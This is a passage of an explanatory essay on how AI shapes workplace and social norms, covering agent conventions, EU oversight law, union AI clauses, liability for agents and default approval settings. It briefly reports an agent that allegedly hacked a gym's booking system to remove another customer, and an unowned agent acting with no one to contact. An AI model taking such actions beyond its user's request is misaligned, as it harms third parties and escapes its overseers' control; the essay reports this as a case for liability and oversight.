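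Suppose the software team discusses its reading rule online. Twelve programmers mildly support it and eight mildly oppose it, but all would accept either outcome. If AI makes every message sound more certain, a newcomer will see eight committed opponents and may expect them to stop reading. If AI tilts every message towards the rule, the newcomer will see a consensus that does not exist. Pluralistic ignorance could arise this way without anyone hiding their views. Röttger's readers judged individual writers rather than what a whole group approves of, so this mechanism is still only plausible.

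AI can also influence a text before the writer has formed an opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an opinionated autocomplete tool. The writers increasingly evaluated and built on the tool's suggestions instead of coming up with ideas themselves. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a possible feedback loop in which people influenced by AI produce the text that trains the next models. Developers can filter out machine-written text, but they cannot recover what people would have written without AI's influence.

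### Groups that include machines

AI agents can form conventions among themselves. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a version of the naming game with groups of 24 agents and no people. Each group settled on a shared name. The groups chose some names more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference, so testing one agent would not have revealed the group's bias.

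The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name, compared with about 25% in the human version of the game. Groups of one model abandoned a weaker name without any of these agents present.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cautions that results from AI-only groups need direct tests in groups that include people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one such test in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. In groups of 24, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and saw how similar their descriptions were.

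| Share of AI agents | Final agreement, compared with an all-human group | Who moved more towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher | Agents, though the difference was unclear |
| 33.3% | 23% lower | People |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | People |
| 75% | 4% higher | People |

The groups with the fewest and the most agents both reached strong agreement, but on different descriptions. The group with the fewest tended to describe something like a sitting rabbit, while the group with the most listed triangles and squares, and its human members were less happy with the result. People were generally reluctant to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI, except in the group where agents were the majority. That group had only six people, and all the agents came from one family of models.

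Like the human naming game, these experiments concern conventions, not norms that take effort to follow. But conventions about words can affect norms. If a team's agents all call a change "reviewed" once it has passed its tests, the programmers might start to do the same. A rule that every change must be reviewed would then no longer require anyone to read the code, even though its wording hadn't changed.

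*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) comes closer to studying norms, because the researchers measured what participants expected others to do and approve of. Three people and one programmed agent decided over ten rounds how much to contribute to a shared pot. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated. Labelling the fourth member as an AI did not reduce cooperation, though the researchers had predicted it would. An agent that skips reviews might therefore weaken a team's norm much as a careless colleague would.

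The same influence could support a norm. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which bots that cooperated whatever others did stabilised cooperation among people who might otherwise have stopped. An AI reviewer that checks every change might likewise help keep a team above its tipping share, if the programmers count it as one of the group.

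### Would people notice the loss?

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people may not notice when they lose control of their culture. They can tell when they have lost a job or when their votes stop mattering. But culture shapes what people want, so when it changes, the standard they would judge it by changes too. Sahoo calls this loss "self-concealing" and concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations are not enough to prevent it, because people have to recognise a loss before they can fight it.

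This argument may be impossible to disprove. If silence counts as evidence that AI has captured a culture, and complaints count only as evidence that the capture is incomplete, no observation could count against it. A fair test would need a record of people's earlier standards. Researchers could ask a thousand people which decisions they want to keep for themselves, vary how much each person uses AI over the next year, then ask again and show them their original answers. If AI use had changed many people's answers and most of those people objected to the change, that would be evidence against Sahoo's theory. If most approved, the result would fit the theory, but also the simpler explanation that they had learned something.

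Polls showing rising concern about AI are weak evidence against Sahoo's argument. They suggest that heavier use hasn't yet made people less alarmed. But they ask respondents whether AI is harmful, not whether it has changed their values, and people who fear AI can still absorb its opinions every day.

The experiments offer somewhat better evidence. Some users in Velez's study noticed the bias, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study objected to seeming more extreme. Some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted messages the AI had written for them. These people still had a standard for judging what the AI produced, at least over a few weeks or months. But Röttger's writers kept choosing the AI's version even after a warning, so noticing a problem may not be enough for people to resist it.

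Sahoo's remedies also assume that someone can detect the loss. They include an index of human influence over culture and citizens' assemblies with binding powers over how companies deploy AI. One part of the index divides the variety in AI-made culture by the variety in human culture. It measures variety by Shannon entropy, which for equally common styles is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Suppose people tell stories in 16 equally common styles and AI uses four of them equally often. The score is 2/4, or 0.5. If people then imitate AI until only those four styles remain, the score rises to 2/2, or 1, which is the maximum, even though 12 styles have disappeared.

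Sahoo acknowledges that the assemblies would have to recalibrate the baseline if this happened, but their members would live in the changed culture too. Sahoo also proposes that assemblies review new kinds of AI before companies release them. This would avoid some of the problem, because the members would decide before the new system could influence them.

### AI that hands the decision back

AI could also strengthen the norm by encouraging people to decide for themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants do this. An assistant loses eight points if it makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one option, and two points if it doesn't say that the decision is up to the user.

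*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the remaining tests. The figures cover many aspects of wellbeing besides agency. AI also played the users, so the results show how assistants behave, but not whether real people go on to make more of their own decisions.

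*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which prompting users to examine an AI's advice reduced their over-reliance on it. This is an effect on individual judgement, not on a norm. But if an assistant with a billion users routinely reminded them that a decision is theirs, they might also come to expect one another to check AI's advice. They might equally learn to ignore the reminder, as Röttger's writers ignored the warnings.

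Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid such designs. Röttger and colleagues trained models to select AI drafts that made the writer's stance seem less extreme. This reduced the distortion, but writers were then less willing to accept the AI's text. A company whose assistant leaves more of the thinking to users could lose some of them to a rival whose assistant does more of it for them.

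## Turning norms into contracts, laws and default settings

A law, or a contract that covers a whole industry, can require every company to hand important decisions back to its users. No company could then win customers by taking more of those decisions for them. Formal rules also set a known penalty for violations and show publicly what other people accept.

In the tipping-share model, more code from agents raised c to 5 and the tipping share to 0.83. Suppose a new law adds a fine of 20 and inspectors catch one skipped review in ten. A programmer who skips a review then expects to lose another 2, whatever colleagues do. Disapproval has to offset only the remaining 3, so the tipping share falls back to 0.5. If the law binds competitors too, managers also have less reason to tighten deadlines, which stops c from rising further.

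In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) tested whether a law signals what other people approve of. They asked roughly 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China to judge acts that become illegal past a threshold, such as a speed limit. People judged an act just past the threshold less socially acceptable than a nearly identical one just inside it. A law can therefore change what people think others approve of, though the participants were judging imaginary cases under laws they already knew.

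### When nobody reports a broken law

Without help, inspectors can rarely catch even one violation in ten. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models a society in which much of that help comes from other citizens. Each person has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and chooses a level before meeting a random partner. The law caps the behaviour. The authorities detect any violation in a given pair with probability η. Otherwise, they learn of a violation only if the partner reports it, and only a partner who obeys the law can do so. A law-breaker who is caught pays a fine and must reduce the behaviour to the cap.

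Law-abiding people have a reason to report, because everyone in the model suffers from others' bad behaviour and from a mismatch with their own partner. If a share p of the population breaks the law, a law-breaker's chance of getting caught is

η + (1 − η)(1 − p)

With η at 0.05, that chance falls from about 90% when one person in ten breaks the law to 24% when eight in ten do, so breaking the law becomes safer as more people do it.

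A law far from current practice can therefore fail where smaller steps succeed. Imagine 100 companies, spread evenly from those that read none of their agents' changes to those that read them all. Reading another 10% of the changes costs a company 1 unit, and the fine for breaking the law is 4 units. If the law suddenly requires companies to read 90%, a company that reads nothing would have to spend 9 units to avoid losing at most 4, so it breaks the law and cannot report anyone else. That makes breaking the law safer for the next company, and in the end about 81 of the 100 do so.

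If the law requires only 30%, even the worst company spends only 3, and all of them comply. Once 30% is normal, raising the requirement to 60% costs the worst companies another 3, as does raising it later to 90%. Each step costs less than the fine as long as companies expect the others to comply. This example is simpler than Acemoglu and Jackson's model because it leaves out the mismatch between partners and assumes that companies get used to reading more.

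The model also implies that people who break one AI rule cannot safely report violations of another. If a company bans AI tools that most of its programmers secretly use, those programmers will hesitate to report a colleague who approves unread code.

Acemoglu and Jackson illustrate their model with duelling in a summary for VoxEU. France banned duelling in 1626, and two kings executed officers who took part. Yet French officers fought an estimated 10,000 or more duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, and over 4,000 men died. The witnesses shared the duellists' code of honour and kept quiet. The figures fit the model but are a weak test of it, because there is no count from before the ban and no milder law to compare with.

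Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated tools to screen applicants to commission a yearly audit for bias and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The state comptroller later reported that the city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years.

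As Acemoglu and Jackson's model predicts, a law that relied on reports failed when almost nobody made any, though the reason was different. In their model, partners see each other's behaviour, whereas a rejected applicant can't see whether software rejected them. Gradually tightening the law would not fix that. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so some of the 373 missing audits may not have been required.

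### What unions have won

Workers can see more than applicants can, and a union gives them someone to report to. American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026), a guide from the Writers Guild of America, sets out the terms they won:

- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material".
- A studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material.
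- A studio cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may choose to use it if the studio consents.
- A writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated script gets the pay and credit of its first writer, not a rewrite fee.

The last term removes one of the main savings from generating a script, though studios may still do so. Because the agreement covers all the major studios, none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it. In the model with rivals, this keeps y at 1 among the companies that signed, but not among producers outside the agreement.

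The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and also requires companies to notify the guild in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, according to the WGA's summary, but it has no veto or guaranteed share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The guild had concentrated its bargaining on its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions.

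The guild also relies on custom where the contract is less explicit. It tells members to refuse requests to have an AI transcribe a pitch meeting, because a transcript would give the company written material for free. A writer who refuses alone may lose the job, so this advice works only if most writers follow it.

Nurses in New York have found that an AI clause can be harder to enforce than to win. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals went on strike in January 2026. In February they ratified contracts that included AI safeguards for the first time, according to a statement by their union, NYSNA, *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026). Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) quotes two of Montefiore's clauses. Managers may not require nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override"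 their reasonable clinical decisions. If AI causes "a diminishment" in staffing, the hospital must meet with the union to avoid those effects.

On 28 May, Montefiore told 12 nurses that it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days. The nurses reviewed patients' files and made the case for insurers to pay for the patients' care. The union says the hospital is replacing them with software from Datavant and never held the required meeting. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* reports that Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the technology as a "nonclinical program" for paperwork. Montefiore's managers also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. Datavant's website calls the company an AI platform, according to The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing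 them*.

The nurses have filed two formal grievances. If Montefiore's argument succeeds, an employer could avoid the clause by buying a service and not asking how it works. A better clause might apply whenever outside software takes over members' work, whatever the seller calls it. The contract still gives the nurses a procedure for challenging the decision and lets them use their seniority to apply for other jobs in the hospital. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), one of the nurses asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", which no clause quoted so far guarantees.

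Similar safeguards are spreading. Fortune (2026) reported that NewYork-Presbyterian agreed to some in a tentative deal with more than 4,000 nurses, and *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) describes another contract. Kane, the New York union's executive director, says an earlier agreement at a Northwell hospital on Long Island lets nurses review AI before managers introduce it. Early review matters because the dispute at Montefiore began only after the work had changed.

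Nurses and screenwriters can bargain because their employers need them quickly and cannot easily replace them. Many other workers have far less power. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI clause. The university keeps the right to use AI "in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns at a joint committee. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and most programmers don't. Patients and benefit claimants have no part in the bargaining.

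AI can also weaken the unions that now have power. One of the dismissed Montefiore nurses told The Real News Network that she and her colleagues had expected Datavant's tool only to clear the backlog from their strike. When the backlog was gone, the hospital told them to keep using the tool. Strikes work because employers need the strikers' labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that source of influence.

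### Laws that require a human

Laws can protect people who have no union. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

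The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank might escape the rule by having a clerk click "approve". The EU's highest court narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Guidance from European regulators also requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

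Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

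Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer that screens applicants with AI must still obey Article 22, but until December 2027 its own habits will largely determine whether its reviewers have enough time, training and authority.

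Much may still depend on custom even after the later deadline. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has specified who the human should be or how to enforce the duty of human oversight. McClune writes that in many companies the human is someone who already worked there, and that the system penalises the person with the power to override it.

Some American states reserve certain decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Later that year, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. California's law is in line with public opinion. Of the eight healthcare tasks in Pew's June 2026 survey, Americans were most opposed to AI deciding insurance claims.

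Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah also passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. AI agents already lack that status in most countries, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains, so these laws mainly confirm the existing position. They would matter if a company argued that its agent should be held responsible for its own actions.

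### Who pays when an agent does harm

If an AI agent cannot be liable, someone else must be, but the law often does not make clear who. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had not asked it to hack anything, the developer did not know about the class, and the gym may have left its system poorly protected.

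A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). This directly addresses the responsibility gap, because defendants can't use the machine's independence as an excuse. But *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that such laws don't settle how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the system's design. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps remain, above all for the companies that develop the models.

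Legislators also disagree about how strict a developer's liability should be. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose a $60,000 test would prevent $100,000 of harm, but no developer runs it yet. A court might accept the industry's usual precautions as reasonable, in which case a developer that skips the test owes nothing and saves $60,000. Under strict liability, the same developer would owe $100,000 for the harm, so running the test would save it $40,000.

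Norms matter in negligence law because courts often treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care. If most companies read the code their AI agents write, a company that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself. This also protects careless companies when most of their industry is careless too.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person inside a self-driving car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy, according to interface, a European think tank. This protects the occupant from becoming a moral crumple zone. Liability is harder to assign for AI agents, because one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third connect it to a customer's accounts. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that liability could restrain agents,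 but that the law has to change first.

Liability has limits even when the law is clear. Few people would sue over a place in a fitness class, so a developer could cause thousands of these small harms and pay for almost none of them. Nobody can sue the operator of an anonymous agent like MJ Rathbun without identifying them first. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions, before serious harms force courts to improvise.

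### Settings that people rarely change

Tracing is easiest if it happens automatically. A default is what a system does unless someone changes it, and defaults can have large effects. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. Many employees also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, which few had chosen when they had to decide for themselves. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found a substantial average effect, although effects varied widely between studies. Defaults work partly because people take them as recommendations, so a default can signal what others approve of.

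Three default settings would support these norms for AI agents. An approval step makes the agent wait for a person before it does something serious. An activity log records what the agent did and who allowed it. A named owner gives everyone else someone to contact, which Matplotlib's maintainers lacked for the agent MJ Rathbun. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* similarly recommends trace codes and a requirement that people be able to interrupt an agent.

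The software team could set its code-hosting platform to block any change from an agent until a named programmer has approved it. Skipping the approval would then take more effort than giving it. The setting can't ensure that the programmer reads the code, but the team could use the log to find approvals given too quickly for anyone to have read it, such as 900 lines approved in four seconds.

The pension evidence probably applies better to logs and owners than to approval steps. An employee only has to decide about a pension once. An agent may ask for permission every few minutes, and each request gives the user another reason to turn the setting off. In Anthropic's figures, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did. A company can stop its staff from turning the setting off, but they may then simply approve every request.

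### How a required review became a click

A formal rule can fail in a workplace that doesn't support it, as happened at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how a computer system flagged claims where the treatment did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches, without opening the patients' files.

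Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. Cigna disputed the report, saying the system was a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients whose claims were rejected could still have to pay for that treatment themselves.

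The software was much simpler than today's AI. A licensed doctor had signed every rejection, so a law that only requires a doctor's decision would have changed little. Cigna also had the relevant records, since the reporters took the figure of 1.2 seconds from its own documents. People inside the company could have worked out how little time the doctors were spending, but the reviews went on until outsiders objected.
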